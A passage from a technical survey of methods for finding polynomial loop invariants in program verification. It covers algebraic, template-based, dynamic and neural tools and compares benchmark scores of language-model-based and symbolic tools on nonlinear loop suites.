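The second and third equations do not contain n, and they generate all the invariants that relate x, y and z alone. P-solvable methods remove the iteration counter k in the same way.

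### The main algorithms

Karr's algorithm (1976), the oldest of the complete methods, finds every linear equation that holds in a program with linear assignments. One way to compute the same result is to collect states until a new one satisfies every linear equation that the earlier ones share. In the cube program, this happens at the fifth state, n = 4, x = 64, y = 61, z = 30, when the only equation left is z = 6n + 6. Because the updates are linear, all later states satisfy it too.

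Müller-Olm and Seidl showed in 2004 that Karr's algorithm can also find polynomial equations up to a chosen degree if it treats each product of variables as a separate variable. In the cube program, one iteration turns nz into (n + 1)(z + 6) = nz + 6n + z + 6, which is linear in the variables and their products, so Karr's algorithm still works. With a degree limit of 2, it finds eight independent equations. One of them is ny = 3x + y − 2n − 1, and combining it with y = 3n² + 3n + 1 gives x = n³. A limit of 2 is therefore enough for this program, even though x = n³ has degree 3.

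The method is guaranteed to find every equation up to the degree limit, but the user has to choose that limit, and the number of terms grows quickly as it rises. Four variables give 15 terms at degree 2, 35 at degree 3 and 126 at degree 5.

A second method by Müller-Olm and Seidl gives the same guarantee when the assignments are polynomials. It starts with a general polynomial of the chosen degree with unknown coefficients and repeatedly substitutes the loop's updates into it. Each substitution adds a condition on the coefficients and the initial values. Hilbert's basis theorem implies that after finitely many steps, every new condition follows from the earlier ones.

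Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna (2004) also use a template with unknown coefficients, but they replace preservation with stronger conditions that are easier to solve. One of these requires the loop body to leave the polynomial's value unchanged. For the cube program, take the template az² + bz + cy + d. One iteration changes its value by

(12a + c)z + 36a + 6b.

This is zero for all z only if c = −12a and b = −6a. On entry, z = 6 and y = 1, so the template equals zero only if d = 12a. Setting a = 1 gives z² − 6z − 12y + 12 = 0. Every equation found this way is correct, but the method can miss others. For instance, x − n³ equals zero in every reachable state, but the condition rejects it because the loop body changes its value in unreachable states.

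Rodríguez-Carbonell and Kapur (2004) compute with ideals directly. Their method starts with the ideal of the initial state, which has the basis n, x, y − 1 and z − 6 in the cube program, and enlarges the set of states until the ideal stops changing. Adding one state at a time would never finish. After two iterations, n(n − 1)(n − 2) equals zero in every state collected so far, but the third iteration breaks that equation, and each later iteration breaks a longer equation of the same form. The method therefore uses closed formulas to add, in a single step, the states reached by running a branch any number of times.

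This approach can find all polynomial invariants of solvable loops, whose assignments are linear or become linear after a change of variables. A shorter cube program that adds 3n² + 3n + 1 to x directly is solvable, because its updates are linear when n² is treated as a separate variable.

Some loops are not solvable but contain a part that is. Bayarmagnai and colleagues study one that they call Squares, with all three assignments made at once:

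```
// before the loop: x = -1, y = -1, z = 1
while (true) {
    (x, y, z) = (2x + y² + z, 2y - y² + 2z, 1 - z);
}
```

The y² terms cancel in the sum s = x + y, so each iteration replaces s with the linear expression 2s + 3z. From this initial state, s + z + 1 = 0 is an invariant, since the left-hand side starts at 0 and each iteration doubles it.

Two methods by Kincaid, Cyphert and their collaborators look for such hidden recurrences. *Non-linear Reasoning for Invariant Synthesis* (2018) extracts recurrences from a logical formula that describes the loop body, so the body does not have to fit a special form. It keeps the recurrences it can find and solve, including inequalities, but does not guarantee finding every polynomial invariant. *Solvable Polynomial Ideals* (2023), by Cyphert and Kincaid, describes an iteration by an ideal of polynomials over the old and new values of the variables.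 For the cube program, this ideal contains n′ − n − 1 and x′ − x − y, where a prime marks the new value. The algorithm computes the best solvable approximation of the ideal and is guaranteed to find all the polynomial invariants of that approximation. The analysis is monotone, meaning that more precise information about the loop body never leads to weaker invariants.

### What happens to branches

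Many of these methods handle an "if" by ignoring its condition and letting the program take either branch at any time. This is safe, because it only adds runs, and an equation that holds in all the added runs also holds in the original ones. Whether it loses anything depends on the loop. In the following one, which multiplies a by b, it does no harm:

```
// before the loop: x = a, y = b, p = 0, b ≥ 0
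while (y > 0) {
    if (y is odd) { p = p + x;  y = y - 1; }
    else          { x = 2x;     y = y / 2; }
}
// to prove: p = a·b
```

The invariant is p + xy = ab. The first branch preserves it because (p + x) + x(y − 1) = p + xy, and the second because 2x · (y/2) = xy. Neither calculation uses the condition. Bayarmagnai and colleagues prove a general version for loops with polynomial updates and freely chosen branches. For a polynomial f, the equation "f equals its initial value" is an invariant for all initial values if and only if every branch leaves f unchanged.

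In the two-phase loop of Wang and colleagues, x counts the iterations, and w rises by 1 while x < z and then falls by 2. A polynomial equation can express an "or" between equations, since a product is zero when one of its factors is, so (w − x)(w + 2x − 3z) = 0 holds in every reachable state. A method that ignores the condition x < z cannot find this invariant, because it must also allow for subtracting 2 in the first iteration. That would give x = 1 and w = −2, which breaks the equation for z = 10.

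Keeping the condition makes the equation true but not inductive. If z = 10, the state x = w = 15 satisfies the equation, but one iteration leads to x = 16, w = 13, which does not satisfy it. A proof needs the inequalities that determine which factor is zero in each phase.

### How far complete methods can go

Whether an algorithm can find all polynomial equations, with no limit on the degree, depends on the assignments and the branches. The table covers programs that ignore all conditions:

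| Assignments | Loop without branches | Program that chooses branches freely |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | an algorithm exists | an algorithm exists |
| Polynomial | at least as hard as the Skolem problem | no algorithm exists |

The 2018 paper by Hrushovski and colleagues gives the algorithm for linear assignments with branches. Each branch corresponds to a matrix, and each run of the program corresponds to a product of these matrices. The algorithm computes the polynomial equations that all the products satisfy, even though there are usually infinitely many products.

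One of their examples uses three 2×2 matrices. The first two generate all the integer matrices with determinant D = 1, and every polynomial equation that holds for all of those matrices follows from D = 1. The third matrix has D = 0, so any product containing it does too. The equation for all products of the three matrices is therefore D(D − 1) = 0.

Hrushovski and colleagues find it remarkable that such an algorithm exists, because no algorithm can decide whether a program of this kind reaches a given state. The equations describe the smallest set definable by polynomial equations that contains all reachable states, and this set may also contain unreachable ones.

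According to *Algebraic Closure of Matrix Sets Recognized by 1-VASS* (2025), it is still an open question whether an algorithm can find all polynomial invariants of programs with linear assignments and recursive procedure calls. An algorithm does exist for finding all such invariants up to a chosen degree.

*On Strongest Algebraic Program Invariants* (Hrushovski, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2023) proves that no complete algorithm is possible when branches have polynomial assignments. The proof starts from machines whose counters can go up, go down or return to 0, but never fall below 0. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine reaches only finitely many combinations of counter values. A polynomial program simulates the machine, storing each counter as a ratio of two variables. Multiplying all the variables by the same nonzero factor leaves the ratios unchanged, so the program can multiply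 them by a factor that becomes 0 if a counter would become negative, which sets all the variables to 0.

If the machine reaches finitely many combinations, the program's states lie on finitely many lines through the origin. If it reaches infinitely many, no finite collection of lines or curves contains all the states. Computing a complete set of polynomial equations would show which case applies and so answer the undecidable question.

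Nobody knows whether an algorithm can find all polynomial invariants of every polynomial loop without branches. Such an algorithm would also solve the Skolem problem, which asks whether a sequence ever contains a 0 when each term is a fixed linear combination of earlier terms, as in the Fibonacci sequence. Mathematicians have neither found an algorithm for this problem in almost a century nor proved that none exists. Müllner and colleagues turn any such sequence into a polynomial loop that reaches the all-zero state exactly when the sequence contains a 0. They then show that an algorithm for finding all polynomial invariants could decide whether a loop reaches a given state.

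All these results depend on ignoring conditions. Müller-Olm and Seidl proved that if programs with linear assignments can also test whether two expressions are equal, no algorithm can decide in general whether even a linear equation holds at a given program point.

### What the computation costs

These algorithms are not necessarily practical. As of 2023, Hrushovski and colleagues had not analysed their procedure's running time. For linear loops without branches, Ait El Manssour, Kenison and colleagues prove in *Simple Linear Loops* (2024) that the running time is polynomial in the size of the input when the number of variables is fixed. Gröbner bases can also be slow to compute. In the worst case, the time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, though Bayarmagnai and colleagues note that such cases are rare.

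Their own algorithms find all equations up to a chosen degree for loops with polynomial updates. When the initial values are fixed, the algorithm fits candidate equations to the states of the first few iterations, then proves that they always hold. The researchers tested it on ten loops, on a laptop with a 360-second limit. The table gives average times in seconds over five random choices of initial values. The last column is for a faster algorithm that finds only the polynomials that the loop body leaves unchanged.

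| Loop | Variables | All equations, degree ≤ 3 | Degree ≤ 4 | Degree ≤ 5 | Unchanged polynomials only, degree ≤ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fib1 | 3 | 0.34 | 30.79 | over 360 | 0.35 |
| Fib2 | 3 | 25.26 | over 360 | over 360 | 0.34 |
| Fib3 | 3 | 3.1 | 25.12 | over 360 | 0.27 |
| Yagzhev9 | 9 | over 360 | over 360 | over 360 | over 360 |
| Yagzhev11 | 11 | 318 | over 360 | over 360 | over 360 |
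| Ex 9 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 2.63 | 0.35 |
| Ex 10 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 2.61 | 0.38 |
| Markov triples | 3 | 0.36 | 1.28 | 2.87 | 0.51 |
| Nagata | 3 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Squares | 3 | 0.82 | over 360 | over 360 | 0.3 |

At degree 5, the complete search exceeds the limit on six of the ten loops, including four with only three variables. The main problem is the growth in degree during the proof step rather than the size of the template, which has just 56 coefficients for three variables. The proof step repeatedly substitutes the updates into the candidates. With updates of degree 2, each substitution can double the degree, so a candidate of degree 5 may reach degree 40 after three substitutions. Linear updates, as in the cube program, never raise the degree.

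The faster algorithm avoids this growth because it substitutes the updates only once and then solves a linear system. For Fib1, which replaces (x, y, z) by (y, z, 2yz − x), the algorithm finds that x² + y² + z² − 2xyz never changes. But it cannot find equations that depend on special initial values, such as x + y + z + 1 = 0 in Squares, where the loop body doubles the left-hand side, so it stays zero only if it starts at zero.

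The initial values also affect the running time. With the values −1, −1 and 1, the complete search handled Squares up to degree 5 within 2 seconds, but with random values it timed out at degree 4.

A high degree is not always an obstacle. Bayarmagnai and colleagues also tried a loop from NLA-DigBench, a suite of programs with nonlinear invariants, that adds up fifth powers. Both variables start at 0, and each iteration adds y⁵ to x and then 1 to y. The complete search showed that, apart from constant multiples, the loop has only one polynomial invariant of degree at most 6:

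12x = 2y⁶ − 6y⁵ + 5y⁴ − y².

### Adding the missing inequalities

Methods that compute only equations miss part of what most proofs need. In *Interprocedural Algebraic Invariants*, Worrell (2025) gives a loop in which x and y start at 0 and, while x < 100, each iteration adds 1 to x and then adds x to y. His invariant is the equation 2y − x² − x = 0 together with the bounds 0 ≤ x ≤ 100. Proving that y = 5050 at the end requires the upper bound as well as the equation, just as the proof for the countdown loop required x ≥ 0.

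Intervals or polyhedra can often supply such bounds. Every program has a strongest set of polynomial equations, even where no algorithm can find it, but Hrushovski and colleagues (2023) point out that a program need not have a strongest convex polyhedral invariant, because it may always be possible to tighten the polyhedron further. Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues (2020) search for polynomial inequalities directly, using theorems that express a positive polynomial in terms of sums of squares.

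In the cube program, the missing clause is n ≤ m. It holds on entry because n = 0 and m ≥ 0, and the guard n < m ensures that it still holds after each iteration increments n. At exit n ≥ m, so n = m and x = m³. Methods that ignore the guard cannot derive n ≤ m. If the guard were n ≠ m, the exit condition would give n = m, and the three equations would suffice to prove the assertion.

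## Fitting polynomial templates to runs and constraints

A tool can also find polynomial equations without solving recurrences. It runs the program, records the variables' values each time execution reaches the loop head, and looks for equations that fit all the recorded states. *Using Dynamic Analysis to Discover Polynomial and Array Invariants* (Nguyen, Kapur and colleagues, 2012) introduced a tool of this kind, which later papers call DIG.

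DIG starts with a template that contains every monomial up to a chosen degree. A monomial is either the constant 1 or a product of variables, such as y²z. For the variables y and z of the cube program, there are six monomials of degree at most 2, so the template is

c₁ + c₂y + c₃z + c₄y² + c₅yz + c₆z² = 0.

This is nonlinear in y and z but linear in the unknown coefficients, so each recorded state gives a linear equation in those coefficients. The table lists what each coefficient is multiplied by in the first five states.

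| State (y, z) | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ | c₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| (7, 12) | 1 | 7 | 12 | 49 | 84 | 144 |
| (19, 18) | 1 | 19 | 18 | 361 | 342 | 324 |
| (37, 24) | 1 | 37 | 24 | 1,369 | 888 | 576 |
| (61, 30) | 1 | 61 | 30 | 3,721 | 1,830 | 900 |

The solutions of such a system form its null space. Gaussian elimination shows that they are all multiples of c₁ = 12, c₂ = −12, c₃ = −6, c₄ = c₅ = 0, c₆ = 1. The fitted equation is z² − 6z − 12y + 12 = 0, the same one that eliminating n produced.

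With only the first four states, the null space would have two dimensions, and other equations would also fit, such as (z − y − 5)(y − 3z + 35) = 0. The factor z − y − 5 is zero in the first two states and y − 3z + 35 is zero in the next two, but in the fifth state their product is −216. An equation that fits the recorded states but fails in some other reachable state is spurious. Recording more states can remove spurious equations and never removes a true one, but no finite number of states proves that an equation always holds.

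According to *Solvable Polynomial Ideals*, templates have the advantage of working with any arrangement of loops and branches. As with Müller-Olm and Seidl's methods, the search covers only equations up to the chosen degree.

### How the template grows

A template with v variables and degree d has (v + d)! / (v! d!) monomials. The table applies this formula to programs from the NLA suite, a collection of 27 textbook arithmetic programs. The variable counts and degrees in the last four rows come from *Learning Nonlinear Loop Invariants with Gated Continuous Logic Networks* (Yao, Ryan and colleagues, 2020).

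| Template | Variables | Degree | Monomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube program, y and z only | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Cube program, n, x, y and z | 4 | 3 | 35 |
| Extended greatest common divisor (egcd3) | 13 | 2 | 105 |
| Knuth's factoring program (knuth) | 8 | 3 | 165 |
| Sum of fifth powers (ps6) | 4 | 6 | 210 |
| Most variables with the highest degree | 13 | 6 | 27,132 |

A tool that used one template for all 27 programs would need all 27,132 monomials, even though no program in the suite has both 13 variables and an invariant of degree 6. According to Nguyen, Kapur and colleagues, the time to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of terms. Solving for 27,132 terms instead of 35 would therefore take about 466 million times as long.

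Later tools adjust the degree to the program. NumInv, a successor of DIG, picks the highest degree that keeps the template within 200 terms, which is degree 5 for four variables and degree 2 for twelve. A user who knows the degree can save time by setting it. On a square root program, NumInv took 20 seconds by default and 2 seconds with the degree limited to 2.

*Generalized Homogeneous Polynomials for Efficient Template-Based Nonlinear Invariant Synthesis* (2016) shrinks the template with a rule similar to checking units in physics. It gives each variable and constant a degree so that all terms in a program assignment have the same degree. For example, if a loop adds 1 to y and then y³ to x, and y and the constant 1 have degree 1, then x has degree 3. Every term of the loop's invariant, 4x = y⁴ + 2y³ + y², then has degree 4, because lower-degree terms can be multiplied by powers of the constant.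 A template limited to such terms has seven monomials instead of 15. The paper proves that if a program has a polynomial invariant and degrees can be assigned in this way, it also has an invariant of this restricted form.

### Removing spurious equations

The 2012 version of DIG tests its equations only against further runs. *Counterexample-Guided Approach to Finding Numerical Invariants* (Nguyen, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2017) presents NumInv, which searches for counterexamples with KLEE, a tool that explores a program's paths using symbols in place of concrete inputs. To test an equation, NumInv inserts a line that the program can reach only if the equation is false, and KLEE looks for an input that reaches it. If KLEE finds one, NumInv adds the resulting state to its data and solves for the coefficients again.

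Nguyen, Antonopoulos and colleagues apply this process to Cohen's division program, which computes the quotient q and remainder r of x divided by y. An inner loop doubles a and b, starting from a = 1 and b = y. A degree-2 template over these six variables has 28 terms.

1. The first fit gives seven equations. KLEE refutes five and leaves x = qy + r and b = ya.
2. The second fit includes the counterexamples and again gives five spurious equations in addition to the two true ones.
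3. The third fit gives one spurious equation.
4. The fourth gives only the two true ones, and NumInv stops.

Spurious equations often have many terms and large coefficients. One that NumInv produced for this program was

ry² − xy² − 72ry + 72xy + 8190q + 1397r − 1397x = 0.

The numbers in the equation come from the inputs the tool had tried. Substituting x = qy + r turns the left-hand side into −q(y − 13)(y − 14)(y − 45). The equation therefore holds in any state where the quotient q is still 0 or the divisor y is 13, 14 or 45, and a single run with another divisor and a nonzero quotient refutes it.

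If KLEE runs out of time without finding a counterexample, NumInv accepts the equation, so its results can be wrong. KLEE also tests only whether an equation is true, not whether it is inductive. Guess-and-Check, a tool from 2013, does guarantee its results, but *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014) notes that the tool does this by accepting only a very restricted language, in which every expression is Boolean or real.

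Nguyen, Dwyer and Visser's (2019) tool, SymInfer, first collects symbolic states, each a formula that covers many concrete states, so that it doesn't have to explore the program again for each candidate. They demonstrate it on a program that divides a by b through counting. Each iteration subtracts 1 from r, which starts at a. It also adds 1 to a counter c, unless c would reach b, in which case it resets c to 0 and adds 1 to the quotient q. After one iteration, the symbolic state "q = 0, c = 1, r = a − 1" covers every input with a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 2.

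SymInfer draws concrete states from these formulas and uses DIG's method to fit equations to them. It found three candidates for this program:

- a = qb + c + r
- qcr = 0
- ar − 12qr − cr − r² = 0

The equation qcr = 0 holds for the first three states when the program divides 15 by 2, but in the fourth state q = 1, c = 1 and r = 12. The last equation also fits the sample by chance. Given a = qb + c + r, it reduces to qr(b − 12) = 0, which is true whenever the divisor is 12. An SMT solver refuted both spurious equations by testing them against all the symbolic states at once. SymInfer then explored the program one branch deeper, found four more symbolic states, and accepted the remaining equation because none of them refuted it. Because the exploration has a limited depth, this is not a proof either.

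### Learning the coefficients with a neural network

G-CLN, a tool by Yao and colleagues, finds the coefficients by training a separate small neural network (not a language model) for each program on the recorded states. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the monomials and outputs a value that is 1 when the sum is 0 and falls quickly as the sum moves away from 0. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to 1 for all states, and the weights become the coefficients of an equation.

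To obtain exact coefficients, G-CLN scales the largest weight to 1 and rounds the others to simple fractions, trying maximum denominators of 10, 15 and 30. For z² − 6z − 12y + 12 = 0, the weight of z² would be 1/12 of the largest, so rounding would first recover it at the limit of 15. The tool discards any rounded equation that does not fit the data. The SMT solver Z3 then tests the result, and G-CLN adds any counterexample to the training data.

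The network also contains gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that training uses to switch clauses on or off. In the experiments, a candidate could have up to ten clauses, each with up to two equations or inequalities joined by "or". The user does not have to specify where the "and" and "or" belong.

High powers dominate the training when G-CLN fits polynomials, a problem that exact equation solving does not have. In the cube program, x³ is already a billion when n is 10. G-CLN therefore rescales the monomials of each state to a common overall size, which does not affect whether their weighted sum is 0. Without this step, it solved only one program in the NLA suite.

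Another problem is that a unit may learn the sum of two invariants, such as x − y − 1 = 0 and x² − z = 0, instead of either one. G-CLN therefore randomly removes some monomials from each unit before training. A unit without x² and z can't learn the sum and may learn x − y − 1 = 0 instead. G-CLN needs this technique for six of the programs it solves.

Long sums of powers produce too few useful states, because the values grow so fast that the lower powers hardly affect the fit. G-CLN can generate extra data by starting the loop from other values, including fractions such as y = −0.6. It treats the initial values x₀ and y₀ as additional variables. For the loop that sums cubes, it learns that 4x − y⁴ − 2y³ − y² always equals 4x₀ − y₀⁴ − 2y₀³ − y₀². Setting x₀ and y₀ to 0, their actual initial values, gives the original loop's invariant. Only the programs that sum fourth and fifth powers needed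 this extra data.

### Scores on the NLA suite

The NLA programs compute quotients, square and cube roots, greatest common divisors, products, factors and sums of series. They average two loops and 20 lines of code. DigBench, the online collection that contains the suite, lists the source code with the invariants a tool should find. According to DIG's project page, many of the programs are now also in SV-COMP.

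The original DIG found all the documented polynomial invariants of 24 programs, though only from runs. On the later set of 27, the three newer tools agree on 21 programs and differ or fail on the rest:

| Program | Task | NumInv | SymInfer | G-CLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| egcd2 | Extended greatest common divisor | no | no | yes |
| egcd3 | Extended greatest common divisor | no | no | yes |
| freire1 | Square root | no | no | yes |
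| freire2 | Cube root | no | no | yes |
| geo3 | Geometric series | yes | no | yes |
| knuth | Factoring | yes | no | no |
| Other 21 programs | | all | all | all |
| Total | | 23 | 21 | 26 |

Most of the failures came mainly from the supporting tools rather than from guessing the equation. NumInv inferred the right invariants for freire1 and freire2, but KLEE cannot run programs with floating-point numbers. On egcd2 and egcd3, NumInv's equation solver stopped responding in more than half of the 11 runs and gave correct results in the others. SymInfer found the invariants of geo3, but Z3 stopped responding while checking them.

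The totals also use different tests of success. Nguyen and his co-authors counted a program as solved if the tool's output implied the documented invariants. Yao and colleagues checked their results with Z3, except four programs involving greatest common divisors, which they checked by hand. The average times of 69.9 seconds for NumInv and 53.3 seconds for G-CLN were measured on different machines.

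The suite was much harder for tools designed mainly for linear invariants. Yao and colleagues ran PIE, which builds invariants by enumerating candidate clauses, on nine of the simpler programs. It solved none of them within an hour.

### Knuth's factoring program

The one program that G-CLN failed to solve looks for a divisor of n by trying d, d + 2, d + 4 and so on. To avoid a new division each time, it calculates the next remainder from the two previous ones. The variable r holds the remainder of n divided by d, k holds the remainder for d − 2, and q is four times the difference between the two quotients. The main invariant is

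d²q − 2dq − 4dr + 4dk + 8r = 8n.

Nothing in the program's text resembles this equation, but it follows from the meaning of the variables. Write n = Ad + r and n = B(d − 2) + k, so q = 4(B − A). Then

d(d − 2)q = 4d(n − k) − 4(d − 2)(n − r) = 8n − 8r + 4dr − 4dk,

and moving the terms with r and k to the left gives the invariant. It is easy to check once someone has found it. The loop has four branches, and each one leaves the value of the left-hand side unchanged, so the equation is inductive without any supporting clause.

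Finding it by training is much harder. The equation uses only six of the 165 monomials, and Yao and colleagues attribute G-CLN's failure to this large number of terms. The sum of fifth powers has 210 monomials by the same formula, but a filter based on how fast the terms grow can remove most of them. For the sum of cubes, the filter leaves six of 70.

Several other equations hold in the program, and a network can mix them with the main invariant. DigBench lists (d − a)(k − t) = 0 in expanded form, where a is the first divisor tried and t is the previous remainder. It also lists an eight-term equation, which is the main invariant minus four times the equation above.

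NumInv found the main invariant in about 85 seconds because it solves for the coefficients exactly, and 165 terms are within its limit of 200. SymInfer failed because the program calls a library function for square roots, which the tool that generates SymInfer's symbolic states cannot interpret.

### Why octagonal inequalities are not enough

NumInv and SymInfer also look for octagonal inequalities, which bound one variable, or the sum or difference of two. They find each bound by repeatedly halving a range, by default −10 to 10. For r − y at the end of Cohen's division, NumInv first confirms r − y ≤ 0 and then tries r − y ≤ −5, which KLEE refutes with a state where r − y = −3. NumInv then confirms r − y ≤ −1 and refutes r − y ≤ −2, which gives r ≤ y − 1.

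Yao and colleagues point out that NumInv does not find the suite's nonlinear inequalities or those with three variables. One example is r < 2p + q, in Dijkstra's square root program. A simpler square root program shows why such inequalities matter:

```
// before the loop: n ≥ 0, a = 0, s = 1, t = 1
while (s <= n) {
    a = a + 1;
    t = t + 2;
    s = s + t;
}
// to prove: a² ≤ n < (a + 1)²
```

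Fitting gives t = 2a + 1 and s = (a + 1)². At exit s > n, so n < (a + 1)², which is half of the assertion. The other half needs the clause a² ≤ n. Octagonal inequalities can't replace this clause. The state a = 3, t = 7, s = 16, n = 5 satisfies both equations and every octagonal inequality that is true of this loop, including a ≤ n and t ≤ n + 2. From this state the loop would stop with a = 3, although the correct result for n = 5 is 2. Given the equations, a² ≤ n is equivalent to the linear inequality s − t ≤ n, which has three variables and so is not octagonal.

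The original DIG can find some nonlinear inequalities. It treats each monomial as a separate dimension and computes the smallest convex polyhedron that contains the recorded states. This computation is infeasible with the 28 monomials of Cohen's division, so DIG considers only three variables at a time, which gives 20 problems with ten monomials each. It can also combine a guard with a fitted equation. In the inner loop of the division, the guard r ≥ 2b and the equation b = ya give r ≥ 2ya.

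G-CLN uses a scoring function that favours tight inequalities. A state exactly on the boundary scores 1. A state that violates the inequality by 1 scores 1/2, while a state that satisfies it by a margin of 1 scores above 0.999. The small penalty for slack pulls the boundary towards the data. With this function, G-CLN learns a² ≤ n for the square root program.

### Solving for inequalities without runs

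Another way to find inequalities is to solve the three conditions directly for the template's coefficients. Colón, Sankaranarayanan and Sipma showed in 2003 how to do this for linear templates, using Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, linear inequalities that have a common solution imply another linear inequality exactly when it is a sum of nonnegative multiples of them plus a nonnegative constant.

The missing clause of the cube program, n ≤ m, makes a small example. Take the template am + bn + c ≥ 0. For integers, the guard n < m means m − n − 1 ≥ 0, and one iteration replaces n by n + 1. Preservation holds if there are nonnegative numbers λ, μ and ν for which

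am + b(n + 1) + c = λ(am + bn + c) + μ(m − n − 1) + ν

for all m and n. Both sides must have the same coefficients, so a = λa + μ, b = λb − μ and b + c = λc − μ + ν. One solution is λ = 0, μ = 1, ν = 0, a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, which gives m − n ≥ 0. Initiation holds because m ≥ 0 and n = 0 on entry.

The lemma replaces a condition on infinitely many states with three equations. Any solution gives an inductive invariant, so spurious results cannot occur. But the equations contain products of unknowns, such as λa, which makes them harder to solve than the linear systems DIG builds from runs.

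For polynomial inequalities, sums of squares can take the place of the nonnegative multipliers, because a sum of squares is never negative. In the square root program, for example, t = 2a + 1 and a² ≤ n together imply t ≤ n + 2 because

n + 2 − t = (n − a²) + (a − 1)².

A tool leaves the coefficients of the squares unknown too, limits the degree of the squares, and searches for suitable values with semidefinite programming, a numerical optimisation method. If the search fails, squares of a higher degree may still work. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) therefore raises the degree gradually and computes a set of suitable template coefficients at each step. Unlike many earlier methods, its algorithm also accepts templates that are nonlinear in their unknown coefficients.

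Runs and counterexamples can also help with inequalities. *Counterexample- and Simulation-Guided Floating-Point Loop Invariant Synthesis* uses them instead of semidefinite programming to find polynomial inequalities for floating-point loops. For probabilistic programs, whose behaviour depends on random choices, *Counterexample-Guided Polynomial Loop Invariant Generation by Lagrange Interpolation* (2015) fixes the degree, determines the coefficients from carefully chosen sample points, and refines those coefficients using counterexamples.

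## How models do on nonlinear loops

Most scores for language models on nonlinear loops come from one suite of 50 C programs. *Clause2Inv* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported that its tool solved 44 of them, at least 16 more than any earlier tool in its comparison. In two 2026 evaluations on the same suite, the best model-based tools solved well over 40 programs, while the best general-purpose symbolic verifier solved 29.

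### Scores on the 50 programs

Wang and colleagues gave each tool 600 seconds per program and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for the tools that need a language model. Nine tools solved at least one program. Their own tool, CLOVER, prompts the model separately for each combination of branch conditions. PAL2Inv also uses a model, but starts from invariants from an abstract-domain analysis. Four of these nine tools use no language model. Eldarica solves constrained Horn clauses, a logical encoding of a program in which the invariants are unknown predicates. CPAchecker and UAutomizer are general verifiers for C programs, and ImplCheck specialises in multiphase loops.

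*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* covers three tools with five older models. The limits were again 600 seconds and 150,000 tokens. For these models, the table gives the number of programs solved in at least one of five runs. The number in brackets is the average solved per run, calculated from the published success rates.

| Tool | GPT-5.1 or no model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
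|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVER | 44 | | | | | |
| LORIS | 43 | 45 (41.6) | 46 (40.4) | 44 (38.8) | 47 (43.8) | 47 (39.6) |
| Clause2Inv | 38 | 42 (38.0) | 42 (36.6) | 42 (35.2) | 46 (41.8) | 43 (39.4) |
| LaM4Inv | 31 | 25 (19.4) | 29 (22.4) | 27 (18.0) | 30 (24.4) | 29 (22.2) |
| PAL2Inv | 15 | | | | | |
| UAutomizer (no model) | 29 | | | | | |
| Eldarica (no model) | 11 | | | | | |
| CPAchecker (no model) | 11 | | | | | |
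| ImplCheck (no model) | 5 | | | | | |

Models have a larger lead on nonlinear programs than on linear ones. CLOVER beat UAutomizer by 30 percentage points on the nonlinear suite and by 6 on the 316 linear programs in the same evaluation, of which CLOVER solved 311 and UAutomizer 292.

Among the model-based tools, the design of the tool matters more than the model. LORIS solved 44 programs even with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of its five models, though it had five attempts at each program. LaM4Inv solved at most 31 with any model. PAL2Inv did worse than UAutomizer. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the analysis PAL2Inv starts from. If the abstract domain used in that analysis cannot express a nonlinear relation, the model has to supply it.

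CLOVER solved one more of the 50 programs than LORIS, a difference too small to mean much. CLOVER was also slower, taking 130.5 seconds per solved program, compared with 51.3 for LORIS and 28.5 for Clause2Inv.

### Why a tool's score changes between papers

LORIS solved 43 programs with GPT-5.1 but 45 with the older GPT-4.1, probably because the number of attempts differed. Wang and colleagues give one count per tool and mention no repeated runs, so their figures are better compared with the averages in brackets. LORIS's score of 43 falls within its range of averages, 38.8 to 43.8 programs per run, and Clause2Inv's score of 38 falls within its range of 35.2 to 41.8.

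LaM4Inv solved 31 programs with GPT-5.1, more than it solved in five attempts with any of the older models, so repeated runs do not explain its result. The newer model may be one reason. The token limit may be another, because LaM4Inv uses many output tokens. With o4-mini, it averaged about 20,000 per solved program, excluding failed runs.

Clause2Inv's scores differ between evaluations even with the same model. Its developers reported 44 solved programs, using GPT-4o-mini according to Wei and colleagues. In the LORIS evaluation, Clause2Inv with GPT-4o-mini solved 42 programs over five runs and an average of 35.2 per run. A difference of a few programs between papers is therefore not evidence that one tool is better than another.

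### Checking UAutomizer's invariants again

UAutomizer and CPAchecker prove a program correct by showing that no execution can reach a failed assertion. They don't have to output an inductive invariant to do this, but they can export a correctness witness, a file that contains invariants from the proof. Wang and colleagues used the SMT solver Z3 to test the invariants in these files against the three conditions, and counted a program as solved only if its invariant passed.

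This step can only lower a verifier's count. If UAutomizer proves a program but the exported formula lacks a clause that the proof relied on, the formula fails preservation and the program counts as unsolved. The same happens if the formula is inductive but Z3 cannot confirm it in time. UAutomizer may therefore have proved more than the 29 programs for which it supplied an invariant that Z3 could confirm.

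Wang and colleagues publish only the count after this step, so the size of its effect is unknown. The effect could be larger on nonlinear programs than on linear ones, because products of variables make the conditions harder for a solver to check.

Re-checking was reasonable here because the aim was to compare tools that produce invariants. Wang and colleagues point to uses that need an explicit invariant, such as proof certificates, and do not present CLOVER as a replacement for UAutomizer.

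### An indirect comparison with algebraic tools

No published study appears to have compared language models with DIG, G-CLN or a tool based on Gröbner bases on the same nonlinear programs. The evaluation by Wang and colleagues comes closest, as it includes CLN2INV, an earlier neural-network tool related to G-CLN. CLN2INV solved none of the 50 programs, but this doesn't show how G-CLN would do, because G-CLN was designed to handle polynomials. Yao and colleagues report that G-CLN's training converged 97.5% of the time on quadratic problems, a 39.2% improvement over the earlier networks.

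The only available comparison is between scores on different suites. G-CLN's 26 out of 27 on the NLA suite is 96%, which is higher than CLOVER's 88% on the 50 programs, but the suites differ in several ways:

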